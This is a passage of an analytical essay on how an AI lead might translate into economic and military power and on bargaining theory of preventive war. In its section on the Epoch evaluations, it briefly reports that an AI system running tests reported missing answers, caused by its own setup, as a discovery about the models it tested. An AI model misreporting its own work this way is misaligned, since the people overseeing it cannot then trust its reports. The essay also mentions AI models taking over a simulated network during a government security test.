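The equation makes A's output infinite at year 50, but real growth would hit limits of energy and materials before then. If it hit them at year 40, A would be only 2.25 times as large as B, so the argument holds only if the acceleration lasts until growth is very fast.

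### Trade, self-sufficiency and precedent

Countries also trade, which undermines the second premise. If trading partners grow as a single economy, the larger trading bloc grows faster, regardless of which single country is largest. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if all the other countries traded freely among themselves, they would outgrow it.

Davidson accepts this and raises the requirement to more than half of world output. He gives two ways to meet it. The United States might reach 50% through its AI lead. He cites Britain's industrial rise as a precedent, though that took far longer than the AI scenarios allow. Alternatively, the United States could form a bloc with its allies, since together they already produce more than half of world output.

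The first way is largely circular, because the United States would have to outgrow the world at a record pace before the mechanism in the equation began to help it. Going from 25% to 50% triples the ratio of American output to everyone else's. That would take 37 years at a growth differential of 3% a year. Doing it in ten years would require 11%, more than double the top of the peacetime range. The second way starts from a real majority, but it shifts power towards a group of countries whose power relative to one another could stay the same.

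No country makes everything it needs. The machines that print the most advanced chips come from one Dutch company, ASML, and rebuilding that industry alone would be very costly. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would keep its majority, and it could use that position to negotiate better terms. It could also withdraw from trade gradually.

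The loss matters less the faster the economy is already growing. Recovering from a threefold fall takes 1.6 doublings, which is about 19 months if output doubles every year but more than 30 years if it doubles every 20 years. Davidson's reply therefore works only late in an economic explosion.

It also depends on every country losing the same proportion of its output. Suppose the leader has 55% of world output, and the end of trade cuts its output to a third but everyone else's only to a half. The leader's share then falls to 45%, below the majority the plan requires. A country that cuts itself off from all the others would plausibly lose more than they do, since they can still trade among themselves.

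The objection from precedent is that a bloc might never form, because its members would know that some of them could later band together against the rest. If 51 out of 100 people with equal wealth can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that people take such risks, that AI might help them make binding promises, that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away. He finds the last two replies most convincing.

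They are the most convincing but cover different cases. A government can hold a single country together, but no single country produces half of world output. The bloc that does would have to rely on ideology and promises to stay together.

### How fast technology would spread

Davidson considers diffusion, the spread of technology to other countries, the strongest objection. Followers can copy the leader's discoveries instead of making their own, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. AI may be especially easy to copy. OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its results, and anyone who can buy access to a model can train another on its answers.

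Companies in the leading country would also have strong reasons to spread AI abroad themselves. AI supplies thinking, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. American AI companies would make more money by helping German factories build robots than by leaving those factories idle, and the robots would then be in Germany. Preventing this would mean blocking profitable sales, which would lower American output to raise America's share of world output.

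Under this equation, diffusion can greatly reduce the ratio between A and B. In the example, B is 12.5 years behind A. If copying cut that lag to one year, the ratio at year 45 would be 1.2 instead of 3.5, and at year 49 it would be 2 instead of 13.5.

Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks this effort would most likely come from an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized control of a government might also attempt it.

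*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, disagrees that it would take a special effort. In an online exchange with Davidson, he argued that leaking, spying and taking products apart all happen at human speed. If the leader's progress became 100 times faster, its rivals would still need months to understand a new product, and by then the product would be obsolete. He added that secrets would be easier to keep once AI systems did the research, because few people would know anything worth stealing.

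Davidson asked why copying would not speed up as much as inventing, given that a copier starts with more clues. He and Kokotajlo were picturing different situations. Kokotajlo imagined that only one country had superintelligence, while Davidson imagined Europeans using American AI, or slightly worse Chinese AI, to copy American products. Davidson granted that in Kokotajlo's situation a six-month lead could be enormous, comparable to having 1,000 times as many researchers who also think four times faster. But he expected the explosion in software to reach a limit eventually, after which the followers would get equally good AI. They could then catch up if the industrial build-up still had years to go.

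The disagreement is then about how fast factories and robots can multiply during the leader's head start. Suppose the United States has 25% of world output and a six-month lead, during which other economies don't grow.

| Doubling time of American output | American share after six months |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 25% |
| 1 year | 32% |
| 3 months | 57% |

Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, which would leave the United States well short of half of world output. Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial explosions to overlap, with much faster doubling. He thinks a small country with a six-month lead could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. A country with 1% of world output would need to double its output about every 27 days to reach half in six months.

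Present evidence fits Davidson's account of diffusion better than Kokotajlo's. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leading American ones with a fraction of the computing power, and American companies sell access to their models around the world. But this evidence comes from a period when people still did most of the copying and companies released most of what they built. Kokotajlo's argument is about what happens once neither is true, so the current gap between American and Chinese companies can't show whether he is right.

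### From half the world's output to domination

Even half of world output is not a decisive strategic advantage. Going from 50% to 99% multiplies the ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's by 99. That takes 15 years if the leader grows 30 percentage points a year faster than everyone else, and between four and five years if it grows 100 points faster. Rivals would see the leader pulling ahead for most of that time, and Davidson deliberately leaves out whether they would use force to stop it.

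An economic lead might also be temporary, because the leader's growth would slow once it reached the limits of technology, and others could then catch up. Davidson's second argument is that the leader could make its position permanent by claiming unused resources first, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that took 90% of the solar system's resources would keep its share even after rivals matched its technology.

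Claiming new resources would preserve dominance more easily than create it. If a country with 60% of world output could claim only 60% of the new resources, its share of output would not change. Its share would grow only if arriving first let it claim far more than 60%, and Davidson leaves open whether it would.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. He imagines a company with a monopoly on advanced AI that buys $1 trillion of machines and buildings and has nine months before a competitor catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. To pass that in time, the company would have to double its stock every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine months. If the stock doubled once a year, passing $400 trillion would take almost nine years. Davidson originally thought such fast doubling unlikely, then added that it looked more plausible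 if the company's AI had already improved itself far beyond AGI.

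## Estimating the delay between AI capability and national power

AI might take a few months to make a country better at breaking into computer networks, and decades to raise the output of its whole economy. Electricity took about 50 years to go from practical use to a clear effect on productivity. If AI took as long, a lead of a few months in AI would hardly change the balance of power between countries.

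### The stages from model to power

A new model adds to national power only once people use it to produce more or fight better. The longest path has five stages.

| Stage | What has to happen | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Companies and agencies get a good enough model and the chips to run it | Prices, export controls, security rules |
| Adoption | Staff start using it for real work | Trust, training, liability for mistakes |
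| Complementary investment | Organisations rebuild their software, records and routines around it | Management time, the age of existing systems |
| Production | Factories make more goods or new weapons | Construction, machinery, materials, energy |
| Trained forces | Soldiers learn to fight with the new equipment | Exercises, doctrine, turnover of personnel |

Many uses skip some of the stages. A tax office needs no factory, for example, and a car maker needs no soldiers.

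Suppose a navy wants an underwater drone that AI helped to design. Access takes three months, adoption one year, complementary investment two years, production three years and training one year, for a total of seven and a quarter years. If AI makes adoption and complementary investment ten times faster, those two stages shrink from three years to less than four months, but the total falls only to about four and a half years, because access, production and training take as long as before. Even if those two stages took no time at all, the total would still be four and a quarter years.

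Adding up the stages overstates the delay when they overlap. If crews train on simulators while the shipyard is still building, the delay is up to a year shorter than the sum.

### Ding's theory and the case of electricity

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that power shifts towards the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, whichever country invented it. A general-purpose technology is one that most industries can use, such as electricity or the computer.

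Electricity shows why new technology takes so long to spread. Practical generators appeared around 1870, but American factories got only about 5% of their mechanical power from electric motors in 1899. Many early adopters replaced their steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around the shaft, but this often required a new building. Productivity in American manufacturing rose sharply only in the 1920s. Pruet and colleagues suggest that companies may be using AI today much as those early adopters used electricity.

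The length of the delay depends on the starting date. Electricity took about 40 years instead of 50 if we count from 1882, when Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York. For AI, a 50-year delay would end in 2062 if it began with the breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and in 2072 if it began with ChatGPT in 2022. Someone who thinks the relevant technology is AGI would say that the delay hasn't begun.

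Electricity also came too late to explain how the United States overtook Britain in manufacturing before 1913. Ding credits an older technology (machine tools for making interchangeable parts) and the many ordinary American engineers who knew how to use it.

### The rival theory of leading industries

Many scholars think early dominance matters more than wide adoption. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who holds that great powers have become dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A country that controls a new industry earns unusually high profits and can reinvest them before its rivals catch up. If this is right, AI could shift power soon after it arrives, because the power would come from the AI industry and would not depend on the rest of the economy adopting AI first.

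Ding's cases count against this theory. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the leading economy. Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but American companies used computers more widely, and Japan never overtook the United States.

Diffusion explains these cases better, though there are only a few and each has other possible explanations. AI might also weaken the mechanism behind Ding's theory. He thinks a country needs many competent engineers to spread a technology. If AI could do their work, a country with few engineers could adopt it quickly, and control of chips and models would matter more. That would bring the world closer to the one Drezner describes.

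In a 2025 article, Ding compared the race to build advanced AI to a sprint, and adopting it to a marathon that starts at the sprint's finish line. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) adds that AI accidents will slow some countries down. Suppose AI adds 3% a year to the leader's output, but accidents and disruption reduce it by 2%, for a net gain of 1%. A follower that gains 2% and loses 0.5% nets 1.5%, so it grows faster than the leader and can eventually overtake it despite starting later.

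### Do people and organisations set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will do more than capability to determine how fast AI transforms society. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They think the length of trials can change, and they want researchers to work out what prevents regulators and companies from testing more drugs by computer simulation.

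*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One of its examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. After a failure like that, a hospital has good reason to test the next tool slowly, even if it is much better.

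Organisations can change much faster in an emergency, as American companies did when they switched to war work in the early 1940s. Those companies mostly used mass-production methods they already knew, so their example is better evidence of how quickly a government can redirect a familiar technology than of how quickly organisations can adopt a new one. Still, electricity spread mainly in peacetime, at a pace that suited factory owners. A government that feared falling behind a rival could pay for adoption and suspend some of the rules that slow it down, so 50 years is probably too long an estimate for such a country.

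### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

AI can do part of the work of fitting itself into an organisation, which electric motors could not do for a factory. It can write the software that connects a model to a company's records and teach staff to use the model. Most offices also have the computers they need to reach a model over the internet.

Old software is one of the main obstacles to adoption, and AI has made it much faster to replace. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using AI agents to move a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent, more than 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work and estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two. Both projects belonged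 to software companies whose staff understood the code, while a ministry with a 40-year-old payments system may have no one who understands it.

OpenAI's November report on its own research gives the broadest evidence of what agents can finish. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates:

| Research tasks | Share that agents finished without help |
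|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% in March, 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs | 79%, August to mid-October |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25%, August to mid-October |

OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing better tasks to hand over. Its researchers also still complained about the agents' judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (2026), warned that AI research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably be slower than these measures suggest.

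Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and set a stricter standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet. This counted as failure because a manager would reject or revise the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a discovery about the models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82%, but none of the six models tested met the standard on any task.

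The Epoch results also suggest that adoption could speed up suddenly. A model that meets 82% of the requirements saves limited time because a person still has to find and fix its mistakes, while one that reliably meets all of them can take over the task. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch has since partly automated that step. If models became reliable enough to take over many tasks in the same year, companies might gain more in that year than in the previous five.

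But progress has been fastest on tasks that are easy to check. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. Much of the work of reorganising a company, such as deciding which department should lose its budget, is open-ended. AI will therefore probably shorten the software part of complementary investment before the management part.

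### What companies report

Estimates of how many companies use AI range from a quarter to more than two-thirds, because they count different things. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. By early October 2026, 24.6% said yes, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Using averages over six surveys, Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the share was 40.7% among companies with at least 250 employees. More than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

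A change in a survey question can look like sudden adoption. In late 2025, the Census figure jumped within weeks from about 10% to about 18% when the Bureau broadened its question from AI used in producing goods and services to AI used in any part of the business, so the earlier and later figures are not directly comparable (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

AI use is also much more widespread than its reported effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of companies used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

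The same executives expected AI to raise their companies' output by 0.8% over the next three years, or about 0.3% a year. Even if only one country received that gain, the added growth differential would be smaller than the one in the slowest shift in the historical table. The forecast may already be too low, because the survey came out in February, before the models that doubled OpenAI's success rate.

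AI companies have adopted AI much faster. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices. The Rundown AI reports that AI led 26% of research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1% in February. The delay is therefore shortest in the industry that builds AI, so a country's AI lead could grow quickly while its factories and armed forces stayed much the same.

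The evidence on China is thinner. According to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding argued in 2023 that China is much worse at spreading technology through its economy than most accounts imply. Chinese companies have since released some of the best downloadable models, which made access cheaper, but companies that use them still have to retrain managers and rebuild old systems. In August 2025 the Chinese government set a target of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. This target is not comparable with the American figures because it is not a measurement and it counts devices as well as agents. A fair comparison would require asking Chinese companies the Census Bureau's question, and asking companies in both countries what they had gained from AI.

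### Military use, and cyber operations as the fast route

Armed forces can be slow to adopt AI even when the rest of the country is quick, and Jackson treats military and economic adoption as separate races. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on assimilation and less on the technology itself. He compared an army that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

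Another expert they interviewed blamed "a visceral belief gap", meaning that leaders know the facts about AI but don't feel its importance. Pruet and colleagues recommend places where commanders can safely experiment with AI. These are opinions from people with long experience of military bureaucracy, and nobody has measured how much assimilation matters. But if they are right, some of the delay would be cheap to remove, since running exercises costs far less than building ships.

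New weapons face the longest delays. A government has to order them, factories have to build them, and soldiers have to train with them, a step James Fearon also stresses. Software for planning or intelligence can run on computers the armed forces already own, but the forces still have to approve it for secret data and convince officers to trust it.

Cyber operations need the least new hardware, because the targets are already online and the attacker needs little more than a model and computers to run it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. No model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until that April. In cyber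 operations, the delay between having a capable model and being able to use it could be months or less.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the models started with more access than the institute intended, so a real government network would probably be harder to break into. After breaking in, an attacker still has to know which systems matter and do damage that the victim cannot quickly repair. Defenders can use similar models, with the same short delay, to find and fix weaknesses first. A cyber advantage might therefore be gained and lost quickly, especially if a rival is only six or seven months behind, the gap Epoch AI found for open models.

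### One lead, three delays

Suppose countries A and B are equally powerful, and fully adopting AI would make either 50% more powerful. A leads in AI by one year, so it starts adopting AI a year before B. Each country's power grows at a steady percentage rate from when it starts adopting AI until adoption is complete.

| Time to full adoption | A's growth differential while B waits | A's largest advantage | If B adopts 10% faster than A |
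|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 81% a year, for 6 months | 50% | A finishes about 11 months before B |
| 5 years | 8% a year, for 1 year | 8% | A finishes 6 months before B |
| 20 years | 2% a year, for 1 year | 2% | B overtakes A in year 10 and finishes a year before it |

The third column assumes that both countries take equally long to adopt AI. If full adoption takes five years, a 50% gain in A's power means continuous growth of ln(1.5)/5, or 8.1% a year. B starts growing at the same rate a year later, so A's advantage stops increasing at about 8%. If full adoption takes six months, A gains the full 50% before B starts.

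The last column shows when faster adoption cancels the lead. B starts a year later but adopts AI in a tenth less time than A, so the two finish together if A takes ten years. If A takes longer, adopting AI faster matters more than having it first. If A takes five years, B would have to cut more than 20% from A's adoption time to finish before it.

The effect of a delay depends on its length and on whether power grows gradually or all at once. The table is based on gradual growth, but a weapons factory adds nothing until it opens. If the whole 50% gain arrived after five years of building, A would have it in year 5 and B in year 6, so A would be 50% stronger for a year. A pure waiting period postpones the advantage without shrinking it, so a long delay does not necessarily make an AI lead harmless.

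B could also start preparing before its AI is as good as A's. Suppose both countries begin to reorganise today, B's AI catches up with A's in three years, and each country can use its newest model as soon as it finishes reorganising. If reorganising takes six months, A then has better AI than B for two and a half years. If it takes five or twenty years, B's AI catches up before either country is ready, and A gains nothing from its lead unless it has already used that lead to get something lasting, such as better weapons or a larger supply of chips.

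## Testing bargaining theory: when fast shifts lead to war

If an AI lead lasts long enough to strengthen an army or an economy, the rival has a reason to act before the gap widens. Bargaining theory is meant to predict when the rival will go to war. War destroys things both sides want, so there is almost always some deal that both would prefer to fighting. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon gave the commitment problem as one reason states sometimes fail to reach such a deal. Nobody can hold a rising state to its promises once it is stronger, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

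Powell turned this idea into a condition for how far power has to shift before no peaceful deal can last. Under ordinary assumptions, Germany's rise before 1914 was much too slow to meet that condition. Some AI scenarios would meet it, though fewer than you might expect from how fast power shifts in them.

### How far power has to shift

Suppose two states divide benefits worth one unit a year, such as territory and trade. If they fight, the winner takes all future benefits, but the war destroys a fraction d of them. The discount factor δ is what one unit next year is worth today, so a δ of 0.95 means that waiting a year costs 5%. The rising state's chance of winning is p. The condition then follows in four steps:

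1. The stream of benefits is worth 1/(1 − δ) today, which is 20 units if δ is 0.95.
2. If the declining state fights now, it wins with probability 1 − p(now) and keeps whatever the war leaves. It can expect (1 − p(now)) × (1 − d)/(1 − δ).
3. To prevent a war, the rising state can hand over all of this year's unit. From next year it can credibly promise only what it could not take by force, because it would break any deal that gave it less than it could win. That leaves its rival at most 1/(1 − δ) − p(next) × (1 − d)/(1 − δ).
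4. The declining state fights if the amount in step 2 is larger than one unit plus δ times the amount in step 3.

Multiplying through by 1 − δ and rearranging gives:

> δ × p(next) − p(now) > d/(1 − d)

The left side is how much more the rising state could take by force if it waited a year, and the right side is what both states save by not fighting. Powell's general version replaces p with what each state could secure by force, but the comparison is the same.

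Suppose a war would destroy 10% of the stakes, δ is 0.95 and the rising state now has a 43% chance of winning. Fighting now is worth 10.3 units to the declining state. If the rising state's chance will be 44% next year, peace could be worth up to 12.5 units to the declining state, so a deal is possible. If the rising state's chance will be 65%, peace is worth at most 8.9 units and the declining state fights. War breaks out if that chance will be above 57%, which means the rising state has to gain about 14 percentage points in one year.

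Germany's share of the combined British and German CINC total rose from 43% to 53% between 1900 and 1914, or about 0.8 points a year. To meet the condition, it would have had to rise 18 times as fast, from 43% to 57% in a single year. That would take a growth differential of 56%, which is far above the peacetime range of 1% to 5% but only half the rate at which American arms production gained on Germany's after 1940.

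The result depends on how much war would destroy as much as on how fast power shifts. If war destroyed 5% of the stakes, a gain of 8 points would be enough to meet the condition, and if it destroyed 20%, the rising state would have to gain 29 points. If it destroyed more than about 34%, no gain from this starting point would be large enough, even one that made the rising state certain to win next year. If it destroyed half or more, no gain from any starting point would be large enough. Leaders who expect a war to turn nuclear should therefore not start a preventive one, however fast their rival is rising.

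The derivation also assumes that the rising state can hand over only what it has this year. Powell explains in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that the rising state could avoid war if it could pay more in advance, for instance by borrowing. He also acknowledges that the condition seems to require very large shifts, and that states can offset part of a shock by spending more on arms. A country that falls behind in AI could likewise buy more missiles, so its chance of winning a war might fall much less than its relative AI capability.

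### A share of CINC is not a chance of winning

The comparison with Germany treats a country's share of CINC as its probability of winning a war. There is little reason to think the two are equal, since Carroll and Kenkel found that this share predicts the outcomes of disputes barely better than guessing. Britain also did not expect to fight alone, and adding France and Russia to its side would change both Germany's chances and how fast they were improving.

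A small advantage in capabilities might also give a large advantage in war. If the odds of winning rise with the cube of the ratio of the two countries' capabilities, Germany's chance of beating Britain would have risen from 29% in 1900 to 60% in 1914, or 2.2 points a year instead of 0.8. This assumption nearly triples the speed of the shift, but the shift is still far too slow to meet the one-year condition.

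Britain and Germany may also be the wrong pair of countries. Britain was the declining state, and it did not attack Germany to stop German industry from growing. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) quotes the historian Niall Ferguson, who argues that Germany believed it was losing the arms race before 1914 and gambled on war before it fell too far behind. Its generals were worried about Russia and France. To test bargaining theory properly on 1914, we would need to know how German leaders expected their chances in a war against those two countries to change.

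### Slow shifts that last

Powell's condition compares one year with the next, so it can miss the slow, persistent shifts that Krainin found can also cause preventive war. The derivation above extends to any number of years T. However generous the rising state is until then, after T years it can insist on whatever it could take by force. No peaceful deal can last if:

> δ^T × p(after T years) − p(now) > d/(1 − d)

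The table shows how much the rising state's chance of winning must increase to lead to war, if that chance starts at 43% and war destroys 10% of the stakes. It converts each increase into a difference in growth rates by treating p, the chance of winning, as the rising state's share of the two countries' combined power.

| Length of the shift | Gain needed if δ = 0.95 | Growth differential, % a year | Gain needed if δ = 0.99 | Growth differential, % a year |
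|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14 points | 56 | 12 points | 47 |
| 3 years | 20 points | 27 | 13 points | 17 |
| 5 years | 27 points | 23 | 14 points | 11 |
| 10 years | 47 points | 25 | 17 points | 7 |
| 20 years | No gain is enough | – | 23 points | 5 |

If leaders discount the future by 5% a year, no shift that takes longer than 12 years can meet the condition from this starting point, because the losses are too distant to be worth a war today. If they discount it by 1%, a differential of 5% a year for 20 years is enough, and that is within the historical range. With that discount rate and the cubed odds from the previous example, Germany's gain on Britain between 1900 and 1914 would also have met the condition. Whether Germany's rise was too slow therefore depends on the discount rate and the exponent applied to the odds, and nobody has measured either.

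A fast shift can also be too small to cause a war. In the fastest example from the previous section, the leader becomes 50% stronger than its rival at a growth differential of 81% a year, but its share of the two countries' combined power rises only from 50% to 60%. With δ at 0.95, this shift would cause a war only if fighting destroyed less than about 8% of the stakes, unless a 50% advantage in power gives the leader much more than a 60% chance of winning.

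Economic growth makes distant losses matter more. If the benefits at stake grow by 4% a year, a δ of 0.95 has about the same effect as one of 0.99 with no growth, because there is more to lose in each later year. Even an AI boom that enriched both countries equally could therefore make a declining state more willing to fight over a slow shift.

Choosing the wrong period can also easily lead to a mistake. If we apply the one-step condition to months instead of years, the rising state has to gain 11 points in a single month to meet it, so a gain of 14 points spread evenly over a year looks safe. The version with T years avoids this because it applies to the whole shift. It shows that peace cannot last through the shift, but not when war will start, which fits Krainin's finding that war sometimes comes only after a delay.

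### Causes of war that do not need a fast rise

Powell shows that an advantage in striking first works like a sudden shift in power, because a state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to attack first. Suppose each of two equal countries has a 56% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 44% chance if its rival does. If war destroys 10% of the stakes, a gap of more than 11 points is enough to make patient states fight, and here the gap is 12. AI could create such an advantage by letting an attacker disable the other side's communications in the first hour, even if both economies were growing at the same rate.

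Powell also describes how war can start without any shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a war that eliminated the rival would end that expense. If two patient states together spend 12% of their resources on deterring each other and a war would destroy 10%, at least one of them would prefer to fight. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the United States had to stay ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely, the cost might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship.

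The United States kept paying and did not attack. But the letter suggests another way AI could lead to war, in which two countries stay evenly matched but the race becomes too expensive to continue. Faster AI progress would make this more likely only if it raised the yearly cost, for instance by making new equipment obsolete sooner.

### Visible and hidden build-ups

In Powell's main model, power shifts by itself, as it might through economic growth. Debs and Monteiro studied shifts that a government chooses, such as a nuclear weapons programme. If a rival can see the programme, the threat of a preventive war can deter the government from starting it. Because this can prevent the shifts large enough to cause a war, someone who looked only at shifts that happened might wrongly conclude that large ones are harmless.

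A hidden programme is more dangerous, because a government may hope to finish a weapon before anyone notices, and a rival that knows this may attack on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro give the example of Iraq in 2003, when the United States invaded a country that was not building the weapons it feared. They also find that more effective preventive wars are more likely to be fought against countries with no weapons programme, because the threat of such a war discourages most real programmes.

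The larger the shift in power a government expects, the weaker the evidence it needs to justify a preventive war. In an invented example, the rival would lose 25 units if the programme were finished and 10 units if it fought a preventive war. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance that the programme exists is above 40%. If the rival would lose 50 units from the finished programme, the threshold falls to 20%.

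Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but they cannot show what the AI models inside it can do. Pruet and colleagues warn that a rival might find it essentially impossible to see advances that AI makes inside a small data centre, and that the traditional signs of a coming threat could become less useful. Contributors to Kreps and colleagues' collection consider whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. Debs and Monteiro's argument implies that the ambiguity is a large part of the danger.

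Poor intelligence could also prevent war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by an analyst at the research organisation RAND, argues that information about a rival's AI progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify an attack, and that governments have no obvious threshold for launching one. Poor intelligence can lead to war in some cases and prevent it in others because the attacker's expected losses differ. If a government would lose 40 units from a preventive war and only 25 from the rival's programme, even certainty about the programme would not justify attacking. American leaders in 2003 expected to lose little in a war against Iraq, but no government could expect that in a war against a nuclear power.

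More information does not always make war less likely, either. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims and realized that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Similarly, inspecting a rival's AI laboratories would reassure a government only if it found their work acceptable.

### Bargaining over power itself

Chadefaux asks why a rising state would not give up some of its future power to avoid war. In his basic model, states bargain over military resources as well as territory, and war never happens, however large or fast the shift would have been. In the worked example, a state whose chance of winning would rise from 43% to 65% in a year faces a preventive war. If it agrees to stop at 55%, the condition for war no longer holds. It gives up 10 points of future power but still gains 12 without a war.

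States have made such deals. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battle fleets, partly because the American navy was growing so fast. Carrying out the treaty meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which could warn each country if the other began turning its industry towards war. West Germany could still grow richer, which made the arrangement easier to accept than a limit on its whole economy.

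Chadefaux thinks many more of these bargains happen silently, because states hold back when they expect a build-up to provoke a war. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a government that is restraining itself looks much like one that never wanted to expand.

He also describes several ways for such bargaining to fail:

- A state may be unable to give up the right amount. It cannot build half of its first nuclear weapon, and if AGI brings a sudden jump in power, there may be no halfway point to agree on either.
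- The source of power may also be the source of wealth. China might refuse to slow its economic growth to reassure its neighbours, especially if its leaders care less about the distant future than theirs do.
- A concession to one rival weakens a state against all its others. If China limited its military AI to satisfy the United States, it would also be weaker against India.
- Voters, officers or a new government may reject the deal. After the Japanese prime minister Osachi Hamaguchi signed a second naval treaty in 1930, an attacker tried to assassinate him.

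Fast change is another difficulty, because this argument depends more than the others tested here on governments having time to negotiate. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so governments had time to agree on limits and could check compliance. Even then, Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed after 1936. If AI capability doubles every few months, the balance of power may change before negotiators finish, and compliance would be harder to check because a government can copy a model it has promised to delete.

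### The proposal for limits on AI

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. This resembles Chadefaux's solution, because the parties would bargain over capabilities before anyone had them.

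But the proposal comes from companies, which cannot bind governments. A government could run its own AI project or order a company to go past the limit. OpenAI itself describes the most capable systems as increasingly vital to countries, which is why a government might refuse to stop.

The limits would also compare AI with people, whereas the Washington treaty compared rival countries' navies with each other. If companies in both countries stopped at the same level, an American lead of three months would disappear about three months after the American companies reached that level. That would reassure China, but the United States would have to give up its advantage. If only American companies took part, Chinese companies could catch up and move ahead, and the United States would become the declining state.

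Even if every country obeyed a limit on how intelligent its models could be, the countries would not be equal, because the one with more computing power could run more copies of the same model. To limit the shift in power, governments would probably have to bargain over chips as well. Chips are physical and easier to count than algorithms, so the coal and steel agreement is a closer precedent for such a bargain than a promise to limit intelligence.

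### Attacking to prevent or preserve a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash give the most direct analysis of preventive war over AGI. They set out variables that shape the pressure for preventive war, apply them to AGI, and use three scenarios to examine how that pressure could lead to an attack. They judge war unlikely, but more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

Their second finding makes sense because a state with a monopoly on AGI is also a declining state if it expects its rival to catch up. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning while it alone has AGI, and each side has a 50% chance before the leader gets AGI and after its rival does. If each change takes a year, the left side of Powell's condition is about 0.26 for the trailing state before the monopoly begins and 0.28 for the leader before the monopoly ends, so the pressure on the two is almost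 the same.

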